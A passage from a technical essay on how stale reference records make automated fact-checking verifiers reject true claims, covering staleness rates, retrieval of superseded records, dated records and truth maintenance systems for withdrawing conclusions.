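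The formula assumes that refreshes are instant and error-free. A single rate also does not show where the stale records are. If half the records never change and the other half change at a rate of 0.5 a year, the overall stale share is still about 6 per cent, but among the records that can change it is nearly 12 per cent. The higher figure applies to a verifier that mostly receives claims about office-holders and prices.

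### When change is not random

Elections break the assumption. Suppose every seat in a legislature gets a new holder on 2 January of every fourth year, again a rate of 0.25, and the maintainers refresh the reference each 1 January and 1 July. Every member's record is then stale for six months and correct for three and a half years, so the average stale share is 12.5 per cent. If the maintainers refresh on 3 January and 3 July instead, the average falls to almost zero. The average over all possible timings is 6.25 per cent, so the formula works tolerably for a large collection of unrelated events. It is badly wrong for one legislature, because all the records go stale together, just when people are most likely to ask about them. The maintainers can easily schedule a refresh just after the change, since its date is public well in advance.

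Other facts change in different patterns. Shrinivasan and Razniewski note that footballers tend to change clubs every year early in their careers, then every three or four years, and then retire. Figures such as a country's life expectancy change when a statistics office publishes them. Shrinivasan and Razniewski used the words in a player's Wikipedia article to identify whether he had changed clubs within a three-year window. They achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for guessing and 0.75 for using the player's age alone. But the best-performing articles dated from the end of the window and could report the transfer itself, so the 0.83 result is closer to detecting a change than to forecasting one.

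The random model can still be useful for large, mixed collections. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, uses it to analyse refresh policies and checks the analysis against data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, by Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), works out average staleness when changes and refreshes follow other patterns. But a calendar of known events is probably more useful to a maintainer than a better formula.

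### Why better models make the problem worse

A stale share of 6 per cent affects verdicts much more than its size suggests. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, spread evenly over the records, and 95 per cent are true. Assume the model is equally accurate on changed and unchanged facts, and repeats the old value when it is wrong about a changed fact. Assume also that the verifier reads the reference correctly.

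Of the 600 claims about changed facts, 570 give the new value, and the verifier refutes all of them because its records still hold the old one. The other 30 repeat the old value, so the verifier accepts them. Of the 9,400 claims about unchanged facts, 470 are false, and the verifier rightly refutes them. In total it refutes 1,040 claims, of which 570, about 55 per cent, are true.

In general, if s is the stale share and a is the model's accuracy, the share of rejected claims that are true is

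sa / (sa + (1 − s)(1 − a))

With s fixed at 6 per cent, this rises quickly as models improve:

| Model's accuracy | True claims rejected | False claims rejected | False claims passed | Share of rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | 1,880 | 120 | 20% |
| 90% | 540 | 940 | 60 | 36% |
| 95% | 570 | 470 | 30 | 55% |
| 99% | 594 | 94 | 6 | 86% |

As a model improves, the verifier has fewer errors to catch, but it still rejects almost as many true claims because of stale records. Once the model's error rate falls below the share of records that are stale, most rejections are wrong. If records change once every four years, maintainers would have to refresh them about every 17 days to keep true claims to a tenth of all rejections for a model that is 95 per cent accurate, and about every 3 days for one that is 99 per cent accurate.

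The least realistic assumption is that the model is as accurate on changed facts as on others, since its training data also go out of date. If it gets only half of the changed facts right, the verifier rejects 300 true claims instead of 570, and true claims make up 39 per cent of rejections. But 300 false claims now pass instead of 30, because the model's outdated claims match the outdated records in the reference.

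When a verifier marks a strong model's claim as "refuted", that is a reason to check whether the record is still correct before concluding that the claim is wrong. These errors do more harm when developers use verdicts as training rewards, because each of those 570 rejections penalises the model for being more current than its reference.

### How far behind real references are

The most cited measurement comes from Apple's *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (Qian, Belyi and colleagues, 2023), which compared Wikidata with Wikipedia on facts from a random sample of anonymous queries to a virtual assistant. Wikidata lagged by 69 days on average, and by 85 days for facts the team learned of through social media. If records change at a rate of λ per year and each change takes L years to reach the reference, about λL of the records are stale at any time. With λ = 0.25 and a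 lag of 69 days, a little under 5 per cent of records are stale, close to the share under a six-monthly refresh.

The 69-day estimate needs some caution. The properties that Qian and colleagues list as most often stale include date of birth and an organisation's founding date, which cannot change, so the lag must include records that were missing or wrong from the start. It is also a lag behind Wikipedia, which can itself be late. The figure is old too, and *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) repeats it without describing a new measurement. The system in that paper watches Wikipedia for edits and gets most updates for high-priority subjects into a knowledge graph in under two hours, so a lag of months is not inevitable.

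The average may also mislead for obscure subjects, which assistant users seldom ask about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from the rare facts they know, audited its harder questions drawn from Wikidata and found that about 75 per cent of those on company headquarters were stale. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. Readers are least likely to notice errors about such little-known facts, although these questions are not a fair sample of what people ask a verifier.

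The evidence supplied with fact-checking test sets is a snapshot, so it also goes out of date. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) looked for outdated evidence in three test sets. They retrieved newer evidence through Google's AI search and asked three language models to judge each claim from it. When all three models agreed with one another but contradicted the test set's label, the researchers compared the old and new evidence. They attributed the conflict to outdated evidence or missing context in 57 of 500 claims in AVeriTeC (about 11%), 73 of 733 in CoverBench (about 10%) and 245 of 5,000 in FACTors (about 5%).

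These counts are a weak measure of staleness. The three models read the same retrieved text and probably learned from much of the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. In one case, a search about organ harvesting in Mexico returned a report of Donald Trump's Covid-19 diagnosis. All three models sensibly answered "unverifiable", which counted as a mismatch with the label even though the new evidence was irrelevant. In another, the new source gave a footballer's height as 1.73 m where the old one gave 1.72 m, so the models rejected a claim labelled true. That difference is unlikely to reflect a real change. The method also misses any stale label that even one model accepts.

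Eldifrawi and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may be circular, because the models that flagged the bad cases were also the ones under test. Their system's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 78 to 88 per cent after the flagged cases were removed, but removing cases where the models' answers differ from the labels would tend to raise the models' scores even if every label were right. As a safeguard, three master's students compared the old and new evidence for 100 flagged cases without knowing which was which, and largely agreed that the new evidence was better. This supports many of the individual judgements, but it doesn't show how many stale cases went unflagged, and the new evidence may have been better because it was more complete rather than more recent.

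### Choosing which answers to check

Since nobody can refresh everything daily, it would help to know which answers are likely to be out of date. A model's confidence is little use for this, because the model states an answer that was right throughout its training data just as fluently after that answer has become wrong.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for a better sign that a fact is out of date. They collected 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories in Wikidata, covering heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. For each of six models, they marked a fact as changed if the correct answer in April 2026 differed from the one at the end of the model's training data. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise changed facts from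 the model's internal activations. On facts left out of its training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Methods based on confidence or on signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

In a simulation of practical use, the system could look up only 20 per cent of the answers. Choosing them with the probe caught 63 per cent of the outdated ones, while choosing them by the model's uncertainty over its first word caught 45 per cent. The strongest alternative, which didn't use the model, caught 49 per cent. It used the random-change formula, 1 − e^(−ρt), where ρ is how often the fact had changed before and t is the time since the training data ended. That formula has no information about facts that have never changed before, which made up 8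 per cent of the questions. On those, it did no better than chance, while the probe still scored 0.78.

It is unclear how a model could reflect a change that happened after its training ended. The probe might be detecting properties of the question, such as how famous the subject is. To rule this out, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed after one model's training data ended but before the other's did. The model with the older data got the higher probe score in at least 97.5 per cent of cases. The signal therefore depends on the model, though the experiment does not identify what in the training produces it.

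The gain over the constant-rate formula is useful, but it comes from models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the probe needs access to their internals. The probe also works less well on facts that the training data rarely mention with dates. The simulation returned the correct answer for every lookup, so it measured only the choice of what to check. An external verifier whose reference is also stale will confirm the outdated answer.

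### Why similarity search cannot tell old from new

When maintainers learn that a fact has changed, they often add a new record without removing the old one, and the verifier's search then has to find the right one. Many systems use similarity search, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. "The daily maximum for drug D is 40 mg" and "The daily maximum for drug D is 20 mg" have almost the same embedding, and the comparison doesn't account for when each record was written.

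Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared similarity scores for 98 labelled pairs of statements while developing MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents. Statements that contradicted the original had an average similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for statements that reworded it. Changing one value alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. The difference in averages means little with so few pairs, but the scores overlapped so much that similarity identified duplicates with an AUROC of only 0.59, and no cut-off was right more than two thirds of the time. A maintainer therefore cannot safely use similarity to decide whether a new record repeats an old one or replaces it.

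MemStrata uses a fixed rule instead. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the system ends the old record's valid period and starts a new one. On four small tests about changing software, it answered 95 to 100 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 20 to 47 per cent for ordinary retrieval. When Yadav forced the ordinary system to answer, it gave the superseded value 15 to 40 per cent of the time. Yadav was testing his own product on templated sentences with one clear value each, which suit such a rule best. The rule also treats the latest statement to arrive as current. If somebody entered the old leaflet for drug D in December, 40 mg would replace 20 mg.

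Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, used real facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, and asked for the current value of each. Plain similarity search ranked a stale version first for 53 per cent of the 468 test questions. The questions deliberately left out the value, but a verifier searches with a claim that includes one. Stale records may then rank first even more often, because an outdated claim such as "the maximum is 40 mg" resembles the old record more closely than the new one.

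Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5 per cent of the time, but a language model usually has to read several results. Murshed gave two models the top five statements without dates. One of them, Qwen2.5 14B, answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly from plain search results and only 33 per cent after the sorting.

Old versions of a record can cause wrong answers even when they rank below the top result. Murshed compared two retrieval policies that returned the same top result for all 468 questions. One kept old versions in the lower-ranked results, and the other removed them. Qwen2.5 14B was right 98.3 per cent of the time without the old versions and 32.7 per cent with them, a difference of 65.6 points. For the other model, GLM-4.6, the difference was 29.5 points. A developer who checked only whether the top result was current would have rated the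 two policies as equal.

Showing the model the year of each statement removed the gap for Qwen2.5 14B and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. This is the study's most useful result for anyone running a verifier, because it means old records do little harm as long as the model can see their dates. The test covered two models, one style of prompt and template sentences, so the exact numbers will vary. It also assumed accurate dates, but an attacker could supply false ones.

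### Overwriting old records or marking them invalid

Maintainers can overwrite an old record with the new value, or keep it and mark when it stopped being true. The two methods should give the same verdict on claims about the present, but they differ on claims about the past. Suppose the maximum for drug D was 40 mg from January through October and has been 20 mg since, and a verifier checks three claims in December.

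| Claim | Correct verdict | After overwriting, with no dates | With both values and their dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum is 20 mg. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The maximum was 40 mg in June. | Supported | Refuted | Supported |
| The maximum was 20 mg in June. | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |

An overwritten record is more useful if it includes a start date. If the record reads "20 mg since 1 November", the verifier can return "not enough information" for a claim about the dose in June. But it still cannot support a true claim about the June dose, because that dose is no longer in the record.

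To recall old verdicts, maintainers need to know what the reference contained when the verifier gave each one. They therefore have to keep the dates on which they entered and withdrew each record, as well as its valid period, the time during which it was true. When a limit is lowered, they update the reference by adding an end date to the old record's valid period. Correcting a typing error is a revision, so the record gets a withdrawal date but no valid period, because the value was never true.

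A single mark such as "invalid" doesn't distinguish a record that has expired from one that was never true, and existing practice is inconsistent. Wikidata can store start and end dates, so Elizabeth Taylor's two marriages to Richard Burton are separate records. It also has a "deprecated" rank, and *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) distinguishes statements with that rank from those that are merely outdated. *EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for updating knowledge graphs from text, uses the same word for facts that have expired. Its category also includes records that disappeared between two snapshots, some of which editors presumably deleted because they were wrong. A verifier that combined the two sources could treat a former head of government as someone who never held the post.

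Whichever method the maintainers choose, they first have to recognise when two records concern the same fact. Murshed found this easy when every statement gave the subject's full name. Matching on full names and overwriting the old version put the current value first for 97 per cent of questions. The figure fell to 17 per cent when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Linking short names to full ones by their spelling, in both the stored statements and the questions, raised it to 83 per cent. Some mistakes will remain, which is a strong argument for marking old records as ended instead of overwriting them. If a system confuses two people with the same surname and ends the wrong record, somebody can reopen it because its contents are still there.

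Murshed tested ERASE, a method in which a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored facts nearest to each new one. When the smaller of two models made the decisions, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned. For 13 per cent of the test facts, the search afterwards returned no version, old or new.

Keeping everything in StaleBench took 995 stored statements instead of 467, which is little extra storage for a text reference. The greater risk is that the search does not use the marks that show which facts are out of date. In Murshed's trial, Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, but its default search did not take the marks into account and put the current value first only 35 per cent of the time. Giving priority to the valid records raised this to 83 per cent. The trial covered only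 150 facts, but the difference is large, and the stored data were the same in both cases.

The verifier also has to work out which date a claim is about before it can choose among dated records. Eldifrawi and colleagues give an example of a failure to do this. A claim published in October 2020 was that Joe and Jill Biden's income had recently increased. The retrieved evidence showed a fall in 2020 and a rise in 2023. Two of the three models judged the claim true, one of them explicitly because of the 2023 rise, which came after the claim. Another claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said that masks do not protect the public from coronavirus. Given evidence that officials later reversed their advice, all three models judged the claim false, although the reversal did not change what the Surgeon General had said earlier.

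## Withdrawing a record and what rests on it

When maintainers withdraw a mistaken or expired record, they also have to decide which of the conclusions that depended on it to withdraw. Those with independent support should stay. A truth maintenance system is a program that tells the two kinds apart using stored justifications, which link each conclusion to the records it rests on. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes such a program, which re-examines every belief that depends on a changed one.

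The name "truth maintenance system" is misleading. *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983) prefers "reason maintenance system", because the program only ensures that the beliefs it accepts agree with the recorded justifications. Those beliefs can still be false or logically inconsistent.

### Nodes, justifications and labels

The system represents each sentence as a node and ignores what the sentence means. Another program, here the verifier, draws the conclusions and reports each one as a justification. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, writes a justification as

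⟨I | O → n⟩

where n is the conclusion, I is the in-list and O is the out-list. Every node has a label, IN if the system accepts it and OUT if it does not. A justification is valid when every node in its in-list is IN and every node in its out-list is OUT.

For the medicines reference, let g be the rule that a clinic may prescribe up to the label's maximum, s the clinic's stock plan, and w the sentence "a safety warning on drug D is in force". The justifications are:

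- J1 = ⟨r1, g | w → c⟩. The label and the rule together allow the clinic to prescribe 40 mg, unless there is a warning.
- J2 = ⟨r3 | ∅ → c⟩. The special licence allows it by itself.
- J3 = ⟨c | ∅ → s⟩. The stock plan depends on c.

The records r1, r3 and g each have a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. Maintainers withdraw a record by deleting that justification. Nobody has issued a warning, so w has no justification and is OUT. If the regulator issues a warning, w becomes IN and J1 stops being valid, although nobody has deleted anything.

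OUT means that a sentence lacks support, not that it is false. Forbus and de Kleer (1993), in *Building Problem Solvers*, recommend adding a second node for the sentence's negation wherever a program needs to reason about falsehood. The labels on the two nodes allow four combinations, three of which match the verifier's three verdicts.

| Claim | Its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IN | OUT | Supported |
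| OUT | IN | Refuted |
| OUT | OUT | Not enough information |
| IN | IN | None: the reference contradicts itself |

Withdrawing a record can therefore turn "supported" into "not enough information", but it should not produce "refuted" unless something supports the negation.

### Why circular support does not count

A correct labelling is both closed and founded, in Beck's terms. It is closed if the conclusion of every valid justification is IN. It is founded if the IN nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. Every accepted node then has well-founded support, which is a chain of reasons that starts from stored records.

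Suppose an auditor reasonably infers that clinics stock only the doses they may prescribe, and adds J4 = ⟨s | ∅ → c⟩. If the maintainers then withdraw both r1 and r3, c and s could keep supporting each other. With both labelled IN, J3 and J4 are valid justifications for them, so a program that checked one node at a time would find no error. But the labelling is not founded, because each node would have to come before the other. Without the requirement that labellings be founded, a dose that no record permits would stay in the reference for good.

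### Relabelling step by step

Doyle's original account of the procedure was informal and had no explicit way to delete a justification. Beck formalised it and added deletion. To delete a justification J with conclusion n, the system does the following:

1. It removes J. It stores one valid justification for each IN node as that node's current support. If n is OUT, or if its current support is some other justification, no label changes and the procedure stops.
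2. Otherwise it collects n and every node whose present label depends on n, directly or through other nodes, and marks them all "unknown".
3. It examines each unknown node. If one of the node's justifications is valid, the node becomes IN, with that justification as its current support. If all of them are invalid, because an in-list node is OUT or an out-list node is IN, the node becomes OUT. After each decision the system re-examines the unknown nodes that use the node it has just labelled.
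4. Any node still unknown depends on others that are also unknown. If it has a justification whose in-list is entirely IN and whose out-list contains no IN node, the system provisionally makes it IN. Otherwise the node becomes OUT. If a provisional choice would undermine an earlier one, the system resets the nodes involved and tries again.

Suppose J1 currently supports c, the auditor's J4 is also on file, and the maintainers withdraw r1. The system marks r1, c and s as unknown. Nothing supports r1 any longer, so it becomes OUT and J1 becomes invalid. J2 is still valid, so c becomes IN again with J2 as its support, and s becomes IN again through J3.

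Then they withdraw r3. The system marks r3, c and s as unknown, and r3 becomes OUT. J1 and J2 are now invalid. J4 would support c if s were IN, and J3 would support s if c were IN, so step 3 leaves both unknown. In step 4, neither c nor s has a justification whose in-list nodes are all IN, so both become OUT.

| | r1 | r3 | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | IN | IN | IN, through J1 | IN |
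| After withdrawing r1 | OUT | IN | IN, through J2 | IN |
| After withdrawing r3 as well | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT |

If J2 had been the current support for c from the start, withdrawing r1 would have changed only r1's label, and the system would not have examined c or s. This is why the method can work on a large reference.

The system keeps J1, J2 and J3 even when they are invalid. If the maintainers later restore r3, c and s come back without anyone deriving them again. The system also avoids the recovery problem in the Cleopatra example, because a sentence comes back only when one of its own justifications is valid again.

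Maintainers cannot remove c while leaving r3 in place. Forbus and de Kleer point out that a fact with a good justification stays in, so removing it means first defeating the justification. AGM contraction, by contrast, starts from the unwanted sentence and selects what else to give up. A truth maintenance system doesn't make that selection, but it can trace c back to r1, r3 and g so that the maintainers can choose among them.

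### Trouble with out-lists

Out-lists are useful for exceptions such as the safety warning, but they can make the labelling ambiguous or impossible. Suppose a reference has two versions of a drug label, A and B, and somebody records each as current unless the other is. Two labellings are then closed and founded, one with A accepted and one with B. Beck's procedure keeps IN whichever version somebody entered first, which will usually be the older one.

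Some loops also have no correct labelling. Suppose the old label counts as current unless the dose is in dispute, and a checking rule puts the dose in dispute whenever the old label counts as current. If the dose is not in dispute, the old label is current, so the rule puts the dose in dispute and the label loses its only support. Beck shows that the procedure can keep resetting two such nodes forever.

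Deciding whether a correct labelling exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Without out-lists, exactly one correct labelling exists, and simple forward propagation finds it. Forbus and de Kleer call systems with out-lists "surprisingly hard to use" and leave them out of their book. It seems reasonable for a verifier to allow an out-list where it expresses a real exception, and to reject any new justification that would create a loop through an out-list.

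### Keeping every alternative at once

A justification-based system holds only one set of accepted records at a time, so comparing two versions of a label means relabelling the records each time it switches between them. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system works out the alternatives in advance. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester describes this as a single round of propagation that prepares the answers to all later queries.

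In this system, an environment is a set of assumptions, which here are records that the maintainers might withdraw. A node's label is no longer IN or OUT but a set of environments, each sufficient to derive the node. If g is permanent, it does not need to appear in any environment. Leaving out the safety warning, because the system has no out-lists, c has the label

{{r1}, {r3}}

The stock plan has the same label, since it follows from c. If a conclusion needs two nodes, the system forms unions of their environments, taking one from each label. It then discards any environment that contains a nogood, which is a set of assumptions already known to be contradictory. It also discards any environment that contains a smaller one in the same label. For example, {r1, r3} would add nothing to the label of c.

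A second version of the regulator's label, r2, gives the maximum as 20 mg. Only one version can be in force, so {r1, r2} is a nogood. The conclusion "this clinic may exceed the label's maximum", written e, needs both the lower limit (r2) and the special licence (r3), so the label of e is {{r2, r3}}. A conclusion holds in an environment if the environment contains every record in at least one of the sets in the conclusion's label.

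| Environment | Maximum on the label | c: may prescribe 40 mg | e: may exceed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | Not known | Not derivable | Not derivable |
| {r1} | 40 mg | Holds | Not derivable |
| {r2} | 20 mg | Not derivable | Not derivable |
| {r3} | Not known | Holds | Not derivable |
| {r1, r3} | 40 mg | Holds | Not derivable |
| {r2, r3} | 20 mg | Holds | Holds |
| {r1, r2} or {r1, r2, r3} | Contradictory | – | – |

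A verifier can support c without finding out which version is in force, because c holds in both {r1, r3} and {r2, r3}. It would need to find out before supporting the claim that the label's maximum is 40 mg. How to choose among the consistent parts of a contradictory reference is a larger question, but these labels provide information for answering it.

The labels also let maintainers see the effects of a withdrawal before they make it. Withdrawing r1 leaves a conclusion unsupported exactly when every environment in its label contains r1. Both c and s would still be supported, but any conclusion with the label {{r1}} would not.

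The drawback of the assumption-based system is the time and memory it can take. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, which Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* calls more than anyone can work with except in trivial cases. The filters help, but not in the worst case. Suppose a treatment needs 20 separate approvals, and either of two records can establish each one. The conclusion that the treatment is allowed then has 2²⁰ environments in its label, over a million, and none contains another. A justification-based system would need only 41 justifications for the same conclusion, not counting those for the 40 records themselves. McAllester states the general result that answering one query can take the assumption-based system exponential time and memory, even when the justifications are simple and contain no loops, while ordinary propagation takes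 time and memory proportional to the size of the network.

The exponential method can still be faster in practice when labels stay small and queries often switch between sets of assumptions. Forbus and de Kleer advise using the simplest system that suits the task. For a reference with many records and few unresolved disputes, that probably means a justification-based system for the whole reference and an assumption-based one for the disputed parts.

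### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 theoretical computer scientists had to withdraw the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which much of their field rested. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that solving 3-SAT for n variables takes at least 2^(an) steps, for some constant a above zero. On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm that needs about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. As n grows, that exponent becomes smaller than any fixed positive multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false.

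According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds if not thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis to show that some other problem is hard. Each combines a proved theorem, "if the hypothesis is true, problem X is hard", with the hypothesis itself. As a justification this is ⟨hypothesis, theorem | ∅ → X is hard⟩. The refutation makes the hypothesis OUT and leaves the theorem IN. "X is hard" loses this support, but that does not make it false, as Lance Fortnow emphasised two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

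What happened next depended on each result's other justifications. The table gives four cases, for a reference that accepts as premises the two surviving hypotheses in the table's middle column. The notation o(k) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than k.

| Result that assumed the hypothesis | What bears on it now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest set of unlinked points in an n-point network takes exponential time | A translation into 3-SAT gives a faster algorithm | Refuted |
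| No algorithm finds k mutually linked points among n in f(k)·n^o(k) steps | No accepted premise | Not enough information |
| No algorithm finds the fewest colours for a network of treewidth t in 2^o(t log t) steps, apart from a factor for input size | The hypothesis FPT ≠ W[1] | Supported, with a qualification |
| No algorithm solves planar 3-SAT in 2^o(√n) steps | The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which gives a slightly weaker bound | Not enough information, but the weaker bound is supported |

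*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes how results of the kind in the top row became false. It also lists problems that have no known translation of this sort, including several whose solutions must be connected. The refutation does not give faster algorithms for those problems.

The colouring result survives because it has a second justification, as c does. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) collects and extends results that follow from FPT ≠ W[1], the hypothesis that no algorithm finds k mutually linked points in a number of steps bounded by f(k) times a fixed power of n. These results exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large an input must be before a given speed-up appears.

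The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1]. If a reference had stored FPT ≠ W[1] only as a consequence, the refutation would also have made both it and the colouring result OUT. FPT ≠ W[1] stays IN because researchers already treated it as a separate basic assumption. The Satisfiability Hypothesis also has an independent history, dating from 1990. The licence r3 needs the same check for independent support. If the regulator granted it only because the label already allowed 40 mg, its justification should have r1 in the in-list, and withdrawing r1 would make everything else OUT too.

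Earlier in October, an algorithm for another problem had the opposite effect on related results. 3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and researchers widely believed that it takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Williams, 2026) solves it in about n^1.9992. Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that some 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so they can all be solved faster too, and the claims that they take n² steps are false. If a problem X is equivalent to 3SUM, "3SUM is slow" justifies "X is slow", and "3SUM is fast" justifies "X is fast". If X is merely at least as hard as 3SUM, only the first justification exists, so the new algorithm leaves X's difficulty open.

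A reference that stored "X is hard" without its justification could not have distinguished these cases. It would have kept supporting all of the results, or its maintainers would have had to review each one by hand.

The hypothesis also matters little for claims about existing software. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer can hold.

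### Must a belief have a reason?

A truth maintenance system drops a belief that has lost all its reasons. The philosopher Gilbert Harman called this approach a foundations theory and contrasted it with coherence theories, which require only that beliefs fit together. Under a coherence theory, someone may keep a belief after losing the reason for it, as long as nothing contradicts it.

Harman favoured coherence partly because people forget where they learned most of what they know, and keeping track of every reason would clutter the mind. It would be odd to call all those beliefs irrational.

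In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1990) classes Gärdenfors's version of AGM as a coherence theory because it lets an agent change any belief directly, provided that enough of its consequences change too. When maintainers withdraw r1 and r3 from a belief set, the AGM postulates allow c to stay, because c does not imply either record. The aim of losing as little as possible favours keeping it. The verifier's answer to doctors at the clinic would then still be that they may prescribe 40 mg, with no label or licence to support it.

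Gärdenfors relies on a ranking of sentences instead of stored reasons. Doyle objects that the ranking must cover every sentence, although most fields of knowledge are too incomplete and ambiguous for such a ranking. He also objects that the theory requires a unique result when several may be equally good, and that it assumes believing more is always better.

Doyle also discusses a shortcut. When new information conflicts with old beliefs, many programs keep one largest subset of the old beliefs that is consistent with it. This works well on a finite list of stored records, and Doyle cites Bernhard Nebel's proof that it is then as rational as more elaborate methods. But on a full belief set, after a correction that contradicts an old belief, the new set contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ, which is absurd. For example, correcting the dose of drug D would also give the verifier a definite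 answer about the price of drug E.

Doyle himself proposes treating belief change as an economic choice, in which the agent has many partial and sometimes conflicting preferences and picks the outcome it most prefers. He proves that no method of combining such preferences satisfies every desirable condition. His criticism is therefore a strong argument against relying on a complete ranking, but it doesn't prove that reasons must be stored.

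Harman's argument from memory is weak when applied to a verifier, because storing a link between two records takes very little space. A more serious worry is that a true conclusion may lose its only recorded reason. A verifier with three verdicts would then move the claim to "not enough information", which accurately describes the reference, but with only two verdicts the claim would look like a contradicted one.

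### Does a verifier have to store its reasons?

The case for storing reasons can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Some of the conclusions and verdicts that people rely on rest on other records.
2. Maintainers sometimes withdraw records.
3. After a withdrawal, a conclusion should lose its support if no remaining record supports it, and keep it otherwise.
4. Nobody can tell which conclusions those are without a stored list of what each one rests on.

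Therefore a verifier must store its reasons.

Premise 1 is true of the stock plan and of any log of past verdicts, but not of a verifier that looks up each claim afresh and stores nothing, if nobody acts on its old verdicts. There is little doubt about Premise 2, since many edits to Wikidata are corrections.

Premise 3 summarizes the foundations theory, and a coherence theorist would reject its first half. The premise seems right for a verifier, because "supported" describes what the reference contains. A person may reasonably keep believing that the clinic can prescribe 40 mg after forgetting why, but if a verifier labels that claim "supported" when no record supports it, the label is wrong.

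Premise 4 is false as stated, because the verifier can also derive everything again. Forbus and de Kleer similarly argue that truth maintenance systems in general are worth using only when consulting stored inferences takes less work than repeating them. If every check were a quick database lookup, the maintainers could rerun the whole log after each withdrawal and compare the verdicts. They could also find the reasons behind an old verdict by rerunning the check on an old snapshot, once with r1 and once without.

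Rerunning is less attractive when a language model does the checking. Suppose a log contains a million verdicts, each citing five records from a reference of 100,000. Each record then appears in 50 verdicts on average. With stored links, withdrawing one record means rechecking about 50 claims instead of a million. A model may also answer differently the second time, so a changed verdict would not show that withdrawing the record caused the change. The verifier also cannot rerun an inference somebody made elsewhere, such as the pharmacist's decision to stock 40 mg tablets.

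Stored reasons are useful only if the verdicts were actually based on them. In Demir and Canbaz's tests on court decisions, models accepted claims by drawing on their training for the meaning of a statute. A log that cited the decision as the reason would be wrong, and withdrawing the decision would not remove what the verdict was based on. The list of reasons may also be incomplete. If the verifier stopped searching after finding r1, the log would not mention r3, and a program that relied on the log would wrongly withdraw c if r1 were withdrawn. It is safer to use stored reasons to choose which verdicts to recheck, and to let the new check find any remaining support. This requires only one stored reason per verdict.

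The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a verifier needs some way to recover its reasons. Storing them is the practical way when checks take a lot of work, are hard to repeat or were made by somebody else.

Links to records do not cover a verdict of "not enough information", though, because it rests on the absence of any relevant record. Withdrawing a record seldom affects such a verdict, but adding one may overturn it. Doyle's 1977 system already allowed a belief to depend on the absence of other beliefs, which are recorded in the out-list. To use an out-list here, the verifier would have to list records that do not yet exist. It can instead store the claim's subject and property, such as drug D and migraine, and recheck the verdict whenever somebody adds a record about them.

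## Tracking dependencies in collections of ordinary text

A verifier can log the records behind its own verdicts, but many conclusions in a reference come from documents whose authors seldom state their justifications. A truth maintenance system needs those justifications as input. Suppose the medicines reference includes a hospital handbook with the sentence "Our clinic may prescribe up to 40 mg of drug D a day." The author may have relied on the label (r1), the special licence (r3) or both. If the maintainers withdraw r1, they cannot tell from the handbook whether the sentence still has support.

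Citations only partly show which texts depend on which. Authors cite sources they rely on, but they also cite sources to criticise them, to explain why they don't apply, or for background. Even when an author relies on a source, the citation rarely shows which conclusions depend on it or whether they would hold without it. Somebody has to read the text to find out, and publishers employ teams of editors to do this for court decisions.

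### Court decisions

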